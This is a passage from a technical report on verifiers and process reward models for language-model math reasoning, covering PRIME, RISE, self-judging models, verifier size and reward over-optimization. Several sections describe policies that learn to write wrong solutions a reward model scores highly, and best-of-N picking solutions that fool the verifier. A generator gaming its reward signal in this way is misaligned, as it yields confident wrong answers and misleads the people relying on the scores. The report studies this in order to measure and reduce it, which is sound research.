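Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built a reinforcement learning method, PRIME, on this formula. The policy, the PRM and the reference all start as copies of one supervised model, Eurus-2-7B-SFT, which comes from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each iteration then has four stages:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and a program checks the final answers.
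2. The PRM and the reference process the solutions, and their log-ratio gives a reward for every token.
3. The PRM trains on the new solutions with the program's verdicts as labels.
4. The policy trains on the token rewards and the program's verdicts together.

At the start, the PRM and the reference are identical, so every token's reward is zero. The policy learns only from the program's verdicts until training changes the PRM. At 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% over seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, against 36.9% for training on the verdicts alone. Each iteration took about 28% longer, mostly because of the PRM update. The three networks needed no extra GPU memory, because the software moved the idle ones to CPU memory.

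Cui and colleagues also tried training the PRM before reinforcement learning began, using a copy of the supervised model and 500,000 extra solutions from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. A copy without this pretraining produced a much better policy. They explain that this copy learns only from the policy's current solutions, while the pretrained one has adapted to solutions from different models. Because both PRMs started from the same supervised model, the experiment supports training on the policy's own output, but it doesn't show that the policy is a better starting checkpoint than an unrelated model of the same quality.

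This approach greatly reduces the work of developing a reward model. Hugging Face's *Eurus 2 7B PRIME* page lists no reward-model data and a 7-billion-parameter reward model for PRIME, compared with 618,000 samples and a 72-billion-parameter reward model for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The PRIME policy averaged 48.9% on five mathematics benchmarks and the Qwen model 43.8%, but the two also differ in their supervised data and amount of reinforcement learning, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

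### Models that judge their own solutions in text

A model that judges its own solutions needs no scoring output. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RISE, which trains a model to solve problems and judge its own solutions in one reinforcement learning run. The model judges whole solutions, so it is closer to an ORM than to a PRM.

For each problem, the policy writes eight solutions. A program scores a solution 1 if the answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong and −1 if it isn't in the required format. Some solutions then go back to the policy in a prompt to write a short critique and a score, and the policy earns a reward if its score matches the program's. By default there is one judging prompt for every eight problems. The baseline is trained the same way but without the judging task.

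Liu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the averages. The last column is 100 minus RISE's solving accuracy, which is roughly the accuracy a judge would get by calling every RISE solution wrong.

| Size | Solving, baseline | Solving, RISE | Judging, baseline | Judging, RISE | Calling everything wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
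| 1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

Judging accuracy rose by 23 to 48 points, but at 1.5 billion parameters RISE was still no more accurate than a judge that rejects everything (last column). It beat that judge by about 8 points at 3 billion and 12 points at 7 billion. The scores were also more useful at larger sizes. When Liu and colleagues used them to weight a vote among four solutions, accuracy rose by 0.2 points over plain voting at 3 billion parameters and 1.9 points at 7 billion.

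The RISE models also judged their own solutions more accurately than GPT-4o or the 7-billion-parameter *Math-Shepherd* PRM did. Part of the reason may be that they have learned how often their own answers are wrong.

Like PRIME, RISE had to learn from current solutions. When the judging data came from the finished baseline policy instead of the model in training, solving accuracy stayed about the same but judging accuracy fell significantly.

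In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had the model judge its own solution steps. This team is separate from the Qwen team that developed the PRMs in earlier sections. They first tuned Qwen2.5-Math base models on about 29,000 worked solutions and about 4,200 examples of step judgments. A separate PRM selected the steps for those examples, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the judgments. At each point in a solution, the tuned model then wrote six candidate next steps, compared them in pairs, kept the winner, and stored the best and worst as a training pair. Training on these pairs produced the next version of the model, and the cycle ran three times.

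With step judging, the average over six benchmarks rose from 51.3% to 55.7% at 7 billion parameters and from 55.9% to 60.6% at 72 billion. With plain self-rewarding, in which the model judges whole answers, it rose from 51.9% to 53.1% at 7 billion and fell from 57.1% to 55.8% at 72 billion. These averages give equal weight to two small competition sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. At 72 billion parameters, those two sets account for about four-fifths of the gain from step judging, which amounts to eight more problems solved. Gains on the larger benchmarks were between 0.8 and 2.3 points.

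The model's judging skill came from a separate PRM and a stronger model. However, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), work on a method called Self-PRM found that models can develop an internal PRM-like ability during reinforcement learning. The RISE baselines, which were trained only on solving, show little sign of this ability.

### Shared blind spots

If the policy misreads a condition in the problem, a verifier built from the same weights may well misread it too. Suppose a policy gets 30% of its solutions wrong and a verifier misses 20% of wrong solutions in general. If their errors are independent, 6% of all solutions are wrong but still pass. If the verifier instead misses half of this policy's mistakes, 15% of all solutions are wrong but still pass.

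The RISE baselines provide indirect evidence. Their judging accuracy was only 3 to 5 points above their solving accuracy, which is what a model would get by approving nearly everything it wrote. Other patterns could produce the same averages, but AIME 2024 is more informative because almost all the solutions are wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter baseline solved 2.1% of AIME problems and correctly judged 5.0% of its solutions, so it correctly judged at most about 5% of its wrong solutions. The 7-billion-parameter baseline correctly judged at most a quarter of its wrong solutions.

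Before reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter base model correctly judged 45.9% of its own AIME solutions, so training only on solving may have made it more inclined to approve its own work. After training that also included judging, the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly scored about 85% of its wrong AIME solutions.

These figures don't show that shared weights are the cause. The models judged only their own solutions, so a model that approves every solution, whoever wrote it, would get the same results. The exact-match rule also counts a rejection with the wrong negative score as an error. None of the studies in this section measures how strongly a policy's errors correlate with its verifier's.

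A developer can measure it with two model families, A and B, of similar size and quality:

1. Collect wrong solutions from a policy in each family, about 1,000 from each.
2. Train one PRM from each policy's weights, using the same labelled solutions from both policies. This way, differences in training data can't pass for an effect of the weights.
3. Set each PRM's threshold so that both pass the same share of correct solutions.
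4. Measure the miss rate m of each PRM on each policy's wrong solutions, and calculate

$$\Delta = \frac{(m_{AA} + m_{BB}) - (m_{AB} + m_{BA})}{2}$$

The first subscript is the PRM's family and the second is the policy's. If the PRMs miss 34% and 30% of their own families' errors and 27% and 25% of the other family's, Δ is 6 points. With 1,000 solutions per policy, its standard error is at most about 1.5 points, not counting variation between training seeds. A positive Δ favours a verifier from another family, because it means that shared blind spots outweigh familiarity with the policy's style, while a negative Δ favours the policy's own weights.

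The result has to be weighed against cost. The table assumes a 7-billion-parameter policy and two bytes per weight.

| Design | Extra weights in memory | Extra work per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy with a scoring head | 14 GB | one pass over the text |
| Implicit PRM with its reference | 28 GB | two passes |
| Implicit PRM without its reference | 14 GB | one pass |
| Shared network with a scoring output | almost none | almost none |
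| Self-judging | none | writing a critique |

For best-of-N on a server with 14 GB of memory to spare, the evidence favours a separate verifier trained on the policy's own recent solutions. The shared designs make more sense when memory is tightly limited, as on a laptop or phone. In that case the developer should test the network as both a solver and a verifier after training, since several of the losses above improved one ability but weakened the other.

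## Whether the verifier must be as capable as the generator

A verifier copied from the policy starts with the policy's mathematical ability. A much smaller verifier takes less compute to run, but it may have to judge solutions to problems it couldn't solve itself. This can still work well. In Li and Li's experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM raised a 70-billion-parameter generator's score on MATH-500 from 37.4% for a single sample to 51.0%. However, two early papers seem to disagree about whether the verifier or the generator should be stronger.

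### Two results that seem to conflict

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately, using GPT-3 models on grade-school problems. A large generator with a small verifier solved significantly more problems than a small generator with a large verifier. Verification still worked well when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. The researchers suspect that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics to separate a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones, rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly.

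*Math-Shepherd* paired LLaMA2 generators of 7 and 70 billion parameters with reward models of different sizes. A larger reward model significantly improved the results of the 7B generator. When a smaller reward model judged the 70B generator's solutions, the system did worse than majority vote. Wang and colleagues therefore advise using the more powerful model as the verifier.

Both papers give these results only as plots, but invented numbers show how both can be true.

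| Pairing | Majority vote | Verifier's choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small generator, large verifier | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Large generator, small verifier | 75 | 73 | −2 |

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* compares final accuracy, which is higher with the large generator, 73% to 58%. *Math-Shepherd* compares each result with the same generator's majority vote, and by that measure only the large verifier is worth having. Final accuracy matters to a developer who can still choose both models, while the gain over majority vote matters to one who already has a generator and is deciding whether to add a verifier. *Training Verifiers* used a single answer from the fine-tuned generator as its baseline, which is easier to beat than majority vote, so its small verifier might have lost to majority vote too.

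The main results of *Math-Shepherd* show both patterns. One PRM per dataset scored 256 solutions per problem from each of three generators.

| Dataset and PRM backbone | Generator | Majority vote | PRM's choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, LLaMA2-70B | LLemma-34B | 82.6 | 90.9 | 8.3 |
| GSM8K, LLaMA2-70B | LLaMA2-70B | 88.0 | 93.2 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K, LLaMA2-70B | DeepSeek-67B | 88.2 | 93.3 | 5.1 |
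| MATH-500, LLemma-34B | LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 44.5 | 5.1 |
| MATH-500, LLemma-34B | LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| MATH-500, LLemma-34B | DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 47.0 | 1.6 |

The weakest generator gained the most on both datasets, but the strongest still scored highest. Better generators gain less partly because they leave fewer errors to remove. On GSM8K, the PRM removed between 43% and 48% of the errors that majority vote left, whichever model wrote the solutions.

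A verifier can also be smaller than its generator and still be more capable. The 34B PRM gained 5.1 points on the solutions of a generator with twice its parameters, but its backbone was better than the generator at solving these problems.

Wang and colleagues also tested a 7B PRM on one generator, Mistral-7B, before and after reinforcement learning had made the generator stronger.

| Dataset | Generator | Majority vote | PRM's choice | Gain |
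|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | before | 83.9 | 87.1 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | after | 87.4 | 88.4 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500 | before | 35.1 | 37.3 | 2.2 |
| MATH-500 | after | 42.3 | 41.1 | −1.2 |

Final accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 3.8 points, but the PRM went from beating majority vote to losing to it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the initial reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger generator. Another possible reason is that the generator had learned to write wrong solutions that this PRM scores highly, because it had trained against a PRM with the same backbone, apparently the same PRM.

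On 500 problems, margins of 2.2 and −1.2 could each be due to chance. But the gain also fell on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, so the decline is probably real.

### Why checking can be easier than solving

A solver must get every step right, but a checker can reject a solution after finding one wrong step, often without knowing the answer. Factoring is an extreme case, because finding the prime factors of a large number is hard but multiplying them to check the result is trivial. In the worked example at the start of the report, a checker can catch the lost minus sign just by comparing two neighbouring lines.

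A simple model makes this precise. Suppose the generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct solutions at rate t and wrong ones at rate f. Among the accepted solutions, the odds of being right are

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{accepted})} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

If a verifier accepts correct solutions at rate t and incorrect ones at rate f, its acceptance multiplies the odds that the generator's solution is correct by t/f. The verifier's ability to solve the problem doesn't appear in the formula, and any verifier with t above f improves on a single sample.

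With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the odds triple. A generator that is right 40% of the time has odds of 2 to 3, which become 2 to 1, or 67%. A generator that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, which become 27 to 1, or 96%. If the stronger generator makes subtler errors and f rises to 0.6, its odds grow by only half, to 13.5 to 1, which raises 90% to 93%.

A good generator therefore reduces the gain in two ways, by leaving less room for improvement and by making errors that are harder to catch. For a fixed ratio k = t/f, the largest possible gain is

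$$\frac{\sqrt{k}-1}{\sqrt{k}+1}, \quad\text{reached at } p = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{k}}$$

This is about 27 points at k = 3, for a generator that is right 37% of the time, and 10 points at k = 1.5, for one that is right 45% of the time.

The model only covers the comparison with a single sample, so it doesn't explain how a verifier can lose to majority vote. If 60% of the samples for a problem are right, majority vote over many samples almost always gets it right. A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.6 that returns one accepted solution is right only 69% of the time, because it ignores how many samples agree. A verifier can help when the right answer is in the minority. If 30% of the samples give the right answer and 50% share one wrong answer, a vote among the accepted solutions picks the right one only when t/f exceeds 50/30, or about 1.7. The verifier with f = 0.3 meets this condition, but the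 one with f = 0.6 doesn't.

This may be why weighting the votes by the PRM's scores worked better in *Math-Shepherd*. After reinforcement learning, the weighted vote reached 43.5% on MATH-500, against 42.3% for plain majority vote and 41.1% for picking the solution the PRM scored highest.

The formula also treats every problem as equally hard for the generator. If a generator with 90% accuracy always solved nine problems in ten and never solved the tenth, no verifier could improve its accuracy. Real generators fall between these two cases, so the formula overstates the gain from filtering.

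### How errors change as the generator improves

The assumption that f rises with the generator's strength has good experimental support. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers, and had every verifier judge every generator. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problems covered mathematics (2,347 problems from eight benchmarks), general knowledge and reasoning in natural language.

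Each generator wrote 64 solutions per problem. The verifiers judged eight of them, four right and four wrong where possible. The verifiers were ordinary instruction-tuned models that wrote an explanation and then a verdict, so they had no scoring head and no training on step labels.

To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured t only on problems that every generator solved at least once, and f only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. The acceptance rate for correct solutions, t, was mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 with the strongest generators, while the rate for wrong solutions, f, varied much more. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

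With those rates in the odds model, t/f would fall from 3.1 to 1.2 even if the verifier accepted every correct solution. For a generator that is right 90% of the time, filtering would then give 91.6% accuracy instead of 96.6%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the change to the kind of errors that stronger generators make. They had GPT-4.1-mini check about 99,000 wrong solutions for surface-level faults (self-contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers). These faults became rarer as generators improved. A strong generator tends to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

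A PRM would probably find such solutions hard as well, because the error is visible in only one step and every later step follows from the one before. The coarse heuristics that may have worked for the small GPT-3 verifiers would fail here too. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 generator in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* solved only 20.6% of problems in a single attempt, so it probably made many obvious errors that a verifier could catch.

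The comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B is confounded because the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, is also a Qwen model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that reasoning training can strengthen this preference. As models get stronger, they become worse at judging their own solutions but better at judging those of other families. Qwen2.5-72B might therefore have caught more errors from an equally strong generator outside its family. But this can explain only part of the drop, since Zhou and colleagues saw the same trend with nearly every verifier and in all three domains. The trend also held for a verifier with 235 billion parameters and for two other verification prompts.

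These figures may not fully apply to trained PRMs. A developer can train a PRM on labelled errors from the generator it will judge, which might keep f lower than prompting does. But subtle errors are also harder to label, so training may not remove the problem.

### When a stronger verifier helps

Zhou and colleagues then kept only the solutions the verifier accepted and measured the fraction that were right, which is the expected accuracy of picking one of them at random. If the verifier rejected all 64 solutions, they kept all of them.

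With GPT-4o as the fixed verifier, filtering helped weak to medium generators most. On 181 mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, filtering cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. It closed less of the gap for most other pairs, typically 30% to 50% over a whole domain.

On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time and GPT-4o 95.2%. Qwen3-4B with GPT-4o as its verifier reached 95.4%. GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens on average as a verifier and 482 as a generator, so a strong model can write fewer tokens verifying an answer than generating one. This comparison applies to verifiers that write out their verdicts. The saving is per response, so having GPT-4o verify 64 candidates would take more tokens than having it generate one answer.

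Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to find out when a better verifier matters. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong generators. In those cases neither verifier gained more than about 10 points, and often they gained less. The two verifiers were therefore nearly equal mostly where neither helped much, and a strong verifier was most worth using on problems of medium difficulty with weak or medium generators.

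A verifier's problem-solving ability is related to its accuracy as a judge in a similar way. Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the acceptance rate for correct solutions and the rejection rate for wrong ones, so guessing scores 0.5.

- **Hard problems**, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time. Balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 0.65. In the upper part of this range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they judged solutions equally well.
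- **Medium problems**, solved 40% to 50% of the time. Judging improved almost in a straight line with solving, with a correlation above 0.9.
- **Easy problems**, solved at least 80% of the time. Some models that solved nearly everything judged very differently. On the easiest tenth of the difficulty scale, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B were both close to perfect as solvers, but they were about 0.1 apart as judges.

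The easy problems are the clearest evidence that solving and checking are different skills, because a model can answer one correctly and still miss the flaw in another solution to it.

Hard problems also lower t because verifiers, mainly those that write out their reasoning, often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag share a colour. Qwen2.5-3B solved this correctly, but GPT-4o, as the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution.

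On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind. A step classifier doesn't write a reference solution, so it can't make this error in the same way, though it may still give low scores to unfamiliar but valid steps.

Two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can differ in how well they filter. One with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 and another with t = 0.7 and f = 0.1 both have a balanced accuracy of 0.8, but their t/f ratios are 3 and 7. With a generator that is right 40% of the time, 67% of the answers accepted by the first verifier would be correct, compared with 82% for the second.

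### A guarantee for weak generators

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest theoretical case for pairing a weak generator with a good verifier. The verifier checks each step as the generator writes it. The generator must meet a mild condition called α-goodness, which means that after any correct partial solution it produces for a problem, it has a probability of at least α of writing a correct next step.

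An α-good generator can still be nearly useless alone. With α = 0.3 and ten steps, its chance of a fully correct solution may be as low as 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. The proposed system runs it as follows:

1. The generator proposes a next step.
2. If the verifier accepts the step, it becomes part of the solution.
3. If the verifier rejects the step, the generator proposes another, up to a limit of about (1/α) ln(L/δ) attempts, where L is the number of steps and δ is a small allowed chance of failure.
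4. If the generator reaches the limit, the system outputs "I don't know".

For ten steps, α = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 18 attempts per step. With a perfect verifier, the chance that all 18 attempts at a given step fail is at most 0.7¹⁸, or about 0.16%, so the system finishes with a correct solution at least 98% of the time. Because the system retries single steps, the generator doesn't have to get all ten right in one attempt.

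The theorem covers a verifier that has to be learned. Let γ be the share of problems for which the generator is α-good. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training process, the system that Balcan and colleagues construct

- outputs a wrong solution on at most a fraction $\epsilon_s$ of problems, and
- outputs "I don't know" on at most a fraction $(1-\gamma)+\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s+\delta$.

The two error terms depend on how many mistakes the learning algorithm can make before it has learned the right verifier. $M_s$ is the limit on soundness mistakes, in which it accepts a wrong step, and $M_c$ is the limit on completeness mistakes, in which it rejects a correct one:

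$$\epsilon_s = \epsilon\,\frac{M_s}{M_s+M_c}, \qquad \epsilon_c = \epsilon\,\frac{M_c}{M_s+M_c}$$

Here ε is the total error the developer will tolerate, and a smaller ε requires more training problems. If ε is 0.1, $M_s$ is 2, $M_c$ is 18, γ is 0.8 and δ is 0.05, the system gives a wrong solution to at most 1% of problems and declines at most 35%.

A wrongly rejected step usually requires only another attempt, while a wrongly accepted one spoils everything after it. But ruling out wrong acceptances, or soundness mistakes, altogether can lead to many more wrong rejections. With 1,024 candidate verifiers, an algorithm that tolerates both kinds of mistake can find the right one after at most 10 mistakes, while an algorithm that may never accept a wrong step can make as many as 1,023.

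The theorem extends to several generators, as long as at least one of them has probability α of a correct next step at each point. The condition never compares the verifier's ability with the generator's, but what the theorem assumes about the verifier is demanding:

- The set of candidate verifiers contains a perfect one. For a PRM, this means that some setting of the backbone's weights classifies every step correctly. A small backbone probably has no such setting for Olympiad problems.
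- An expert, or a stand-in for one, labels steps during training.
- "Correct" means that a step both follows logically and makes progress, because the definition of α-good implies that the generator can complete any correct partial solution. A PRM trained only to detect false steps would let through true statements that lead nowhere.

Suppose a developer using the step-by-step procedure wants all ten steps to be right 90% of the time. Each accepted step must then be right about 98.95% of the time, or odds of 94 to 1. If the generator writes a correct next step 30% of the time (α = 0.3) and the verifier accepts 90% of correct steps (t = 0.9), the odds model implies that the verifier can accept only about 0.4% of wrong steps. If the generator writes a correct next step 90% of the time, the verifier can accept almost 9% of wrong steps. A weaker generator therefore needs a verifier that accepts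 far fewer wrong steps, though its errors should also be easier to catch.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that the training data must come from the verifier's own interactions with the generator. In their example, the verifier wrongly rejects a good step, and the generator responds with a bad step it would otherwise almost never write. Training data collected with a perfect verifier never include that bad step, so a verifier trained only on those data can miss it. It can accept wrong steps at a higher rate than a verifier trained on the same amount of data from its own interactions, by a factor that grows with the complexity of the verifier class. The case is artificial, but it gives a formal reason to keep collecting labels once a PRM is in use.

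### Long reasoning traces

Current reasoning models write solutions that run to hundreds of steps, with false starts and corrections, and these are hard for a step classifier of any size to judge. Suppose a PRM wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, independently, and the system accepts a solution only if every step passes. An eight-step solution with no errors passes 85% of the time, but a 200-step one passes less than 2% of the time. Lowering the passing threshold for each step lets more long solutions through, but it also raises the rate at which the system accepts incorrect solutions.

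A long trace can also contain a wrong attempt that the generator later abandons. If the solution's score is its lowest step score, the abandoned attempt can give a correct solution a low score. The Reasoning State Propagation method described earlier might suit such traces better because it includes a probability that a step repairs an earlier error.

*OPV* (2025) summarizes a long chain of thought before a verifier checks the process. It reports that verifiers that go through the full trace step by step struggle to find errors that depend on tricky links between steps. Summarizing removes much of the redundant material, so checking takes less compute and the verifier is less likely to be distracted. However, the summary may leave out the faulty line or correct it without noting the change.

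Zhou and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning by the verifier helps, using the thinking versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. These verifiers also rejected fewer errors as the generators got stronger, although the decline looks milder than for the ordinary models. Unlike the ordinary models, they caught more errors as the problems got easier.

### Measuring whether a verifier is strong enough

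Since t and f depend on the generator, a developer should measure both on solutions from the generator that the PRM will judge. With 300 wrong solutions, each from a different problem, the standard error on an f of 0.3 is about 2.6 percentage points. A generator that is right 90% of the time has to write about 3,000 solutions to produce 300 wrong ones.

The measurement helps to explain a poor best-of-N result:

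- If f is high and t is also high, the PRM is missing this generator's errors. Labelled solutions from the same generator are probably the first thing to try, followed by a more capable backbone or one from another family.
- If t is low, the PRM is rejecting good solutions. The threshold may be too strict, or the generator's steps may look unlike those in the training data.
- If t/f is well above 1 but the PRM still loses to majority vote, using its scores to weight the votes may recover the gain.

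Zhou and colleagues tested a similar rule for choosing between a small and a large verifier. They compared the balanced accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on half of the problems and measured filtered accuracy on the other half. On the hardest problems, the two verifiers had similar balanced accuracy, and GPT-4o improved filtered accuracy little. On somewhat easier problems, GPT-4o had clearly higher balanced accuracy and improved filtered accuracy substantially. A developer can apply the same rule to two PRM sizes before paying for the larger one, and should repeat the comparison after each generator upgrade.

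## How verifier size affects search and reinforcement learning

The previous section compared verifiers mostly at a fixed number of candidates. If that number grows, or if a policy trains for longer against the verifier's score, a verifier that helped at first can start to lower accuracy, which is called over-optimization. Larger verifiers can usually withstand more search or training before this happens, but the loss function, the labels and the generator also matter.

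### Why the top-scored solution gets worse

In best-of-N, most of a verifier's mistakes do little harm, because a wrong solution is chosen only if it outscores every correct candidate. Wrong solutions that score this high are rare, so a sample of eight candidates probably won't contain one. A sample of several hundred probably will, and best-of-N will then choose it.

Suppose a generator solves a problem correctly in 30% of its attempts. The verifier ranks every correct solution above the ordinary wrong ones, but a fraction e of all attempts are wrong solutions that it ranks above everything else. Best-of-N succeeds if the sample has at least one correct solution and none of these misleading ones:

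$$P(N) = (1-e)^N - (0.7-e)^N$$

| Candidates | e = 1 in 200 | e = 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 4 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| 16 | 92.0 | 98.9 |
| 32 | 85.2 | 98.4 |
| 128 | 52.6 | 93.8 |
| 400 | 13.5 | 81.9 |

The two verifiers are about one point apart with four candidates and 41 points apart with 128, so a best-of-4 test would barely distinguish them. Real declines are much slower than in this example because many problems have no wrong solution that misleads the verifier so badly.

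Reinforcement learning can also amplify the verifier's errors, because training changes which solutions the policy generates, while best-of-N only chooses among solutions the generator already produces. If a misleading solution gets a high reward, the update makes similar solutions more likely in the next batch. The average reward can keep rising while accuracy falls.

### What happens as the number of candidates grows

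Performance with the 6-billion-parameter verifier in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* improved as the number of candidate solutions per problem rose to 400, then declined. The paper suggests that the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier eventually outweighed the benefits of further search. The verifier had trained on 100 solutions per problem, so it had probably seen few of the errors that turn up only once in several hundred attempts.

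Voting among the top-ranked solutions reduces this risk, because one misleading solution can't decide the answer alone. Voting worked best among the top three to five of 100 candidates, and among about the top 30 of 3,200.

That experiment used one verifier size, but *Math-Shepherd* compared several, pairing each generator with a reward model of the same size. As the number of candidates increased, accuracy fell with the 7-billion-parameter reward models and rose with the 70-billion-parameter one. Because the generator changed too, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verifier size.

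Li and Li show that verifiers of the same size can behave very differently. The table gives best-of-N accuracy on the 70B generator's MATH-500 solutions for five verifiers that started from the DeepSeek base checkpoint. With a single sample, the generator solves 37.4% of the problems.

| Training of the 7B verifier | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 | N = 64 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on steps | 43.6 | 41.4 | 41.6 | 42.4 | 39.8 |
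| Squared error on steps | 41.6 | 42.2 | 40.0 | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| Outcome labels only (ORM) | 45.0 | 46.0 | 43.4 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| Ranking loss, margin 2 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 50.4 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
| Ranking loss, margin 4 | 47.2 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 47.8 |

With 8 candidates, the cross-entropy PRM scored 6.2 points higher than a single sample, but with 128 it scored only 2.4 points higher. With 500 problems, that 3.8-point drop could partly be chance, but the squared-error and outcome-only models also did worse with 128 candidates than with 8. Neither ranking-loss model did, so size can't be the only cause.

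The ranking loss doesn't always prevent a decline either. In Li and Li's ablations, accuracy with a PRM trained at a margin of 16 fell from 42.4% to 39.0% over the same range. With a version of the loss that also ranked the wrong steps against each other, at a margin of 8, accuracy fell from 43.8% to 37.4%, no better than a single sample.

The generator also affects when a verifier reaches its peak. The same cross-entropy PRM kept improving on the two weaker generators, from 33.6% to 42.0% on the 7B one and from 30.4% to 37.0% on the 13B one. A stronger generator's errors are harder to catch, so a verifier can peak sooner. A developer who replaces the generator should therefore look for the peak again.

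Finding the peak doesn't require a separate experiment for each number of candidates. The developer can sample the largest planned N once per problem, sort the solutions by score from highest to lowest, and set $c_j$ to 1 if the j-th solution is correct and 0 if not. The expected accuracy of best-of-n for any smaller n is

$$A(n) = \sum_{j=1}^{N-n+1} \frac{\binom{N-j}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, c_j$$

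The fraction is the probability that the j-th solution scores highest in a random subset of n solutions. Averaging A(n) over problems gives the whole curve from one set of samples.

### A scaling law for over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard study of how over-optimization depends on reward-model size. Its reward models scored whole responses to general requests. Because human labels are expensive, the study used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against each proxy and measured the gold score.

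They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which records how far the distribution of responses has moved from the initial policy's. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

The distance d is about 1.1 for 8 candidates, 2.0 for 128 and 3.2 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from the initial policy's average, follows

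$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a fit made afterwards.

In both formulas, α sets how quickly the score rises at first and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β). It falls slowly as n increases further, because d grows only with the square root of log n. If a verifier's score peaked at 400 candidates, the formula implies that it would lose about 4% of its gain by 3,200.

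The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. The peak is then at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

so a small fall in β can move it a long way. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.30, the peak score is 3.1 at a distance of 10. Lowering β to 0.25 raises the peak score to 5.0 and doubles the distance. If these forms hold for a PRM, a larger backbone extends the useful range of reinforcement learning as well as improving the policy at any given distance.

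Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy's scores makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but under simple assumptions about the noise it never makes the gold score fall. They think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of its training data, and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They take the decline in β as a sign that larger reward models are more robust on such responses.

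More labels also reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size performed close to chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but training on four times as many did. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust, whether they reached that loss through size or data. If that holds, a developer could compare the price of more labels with the price of a larger backbone.

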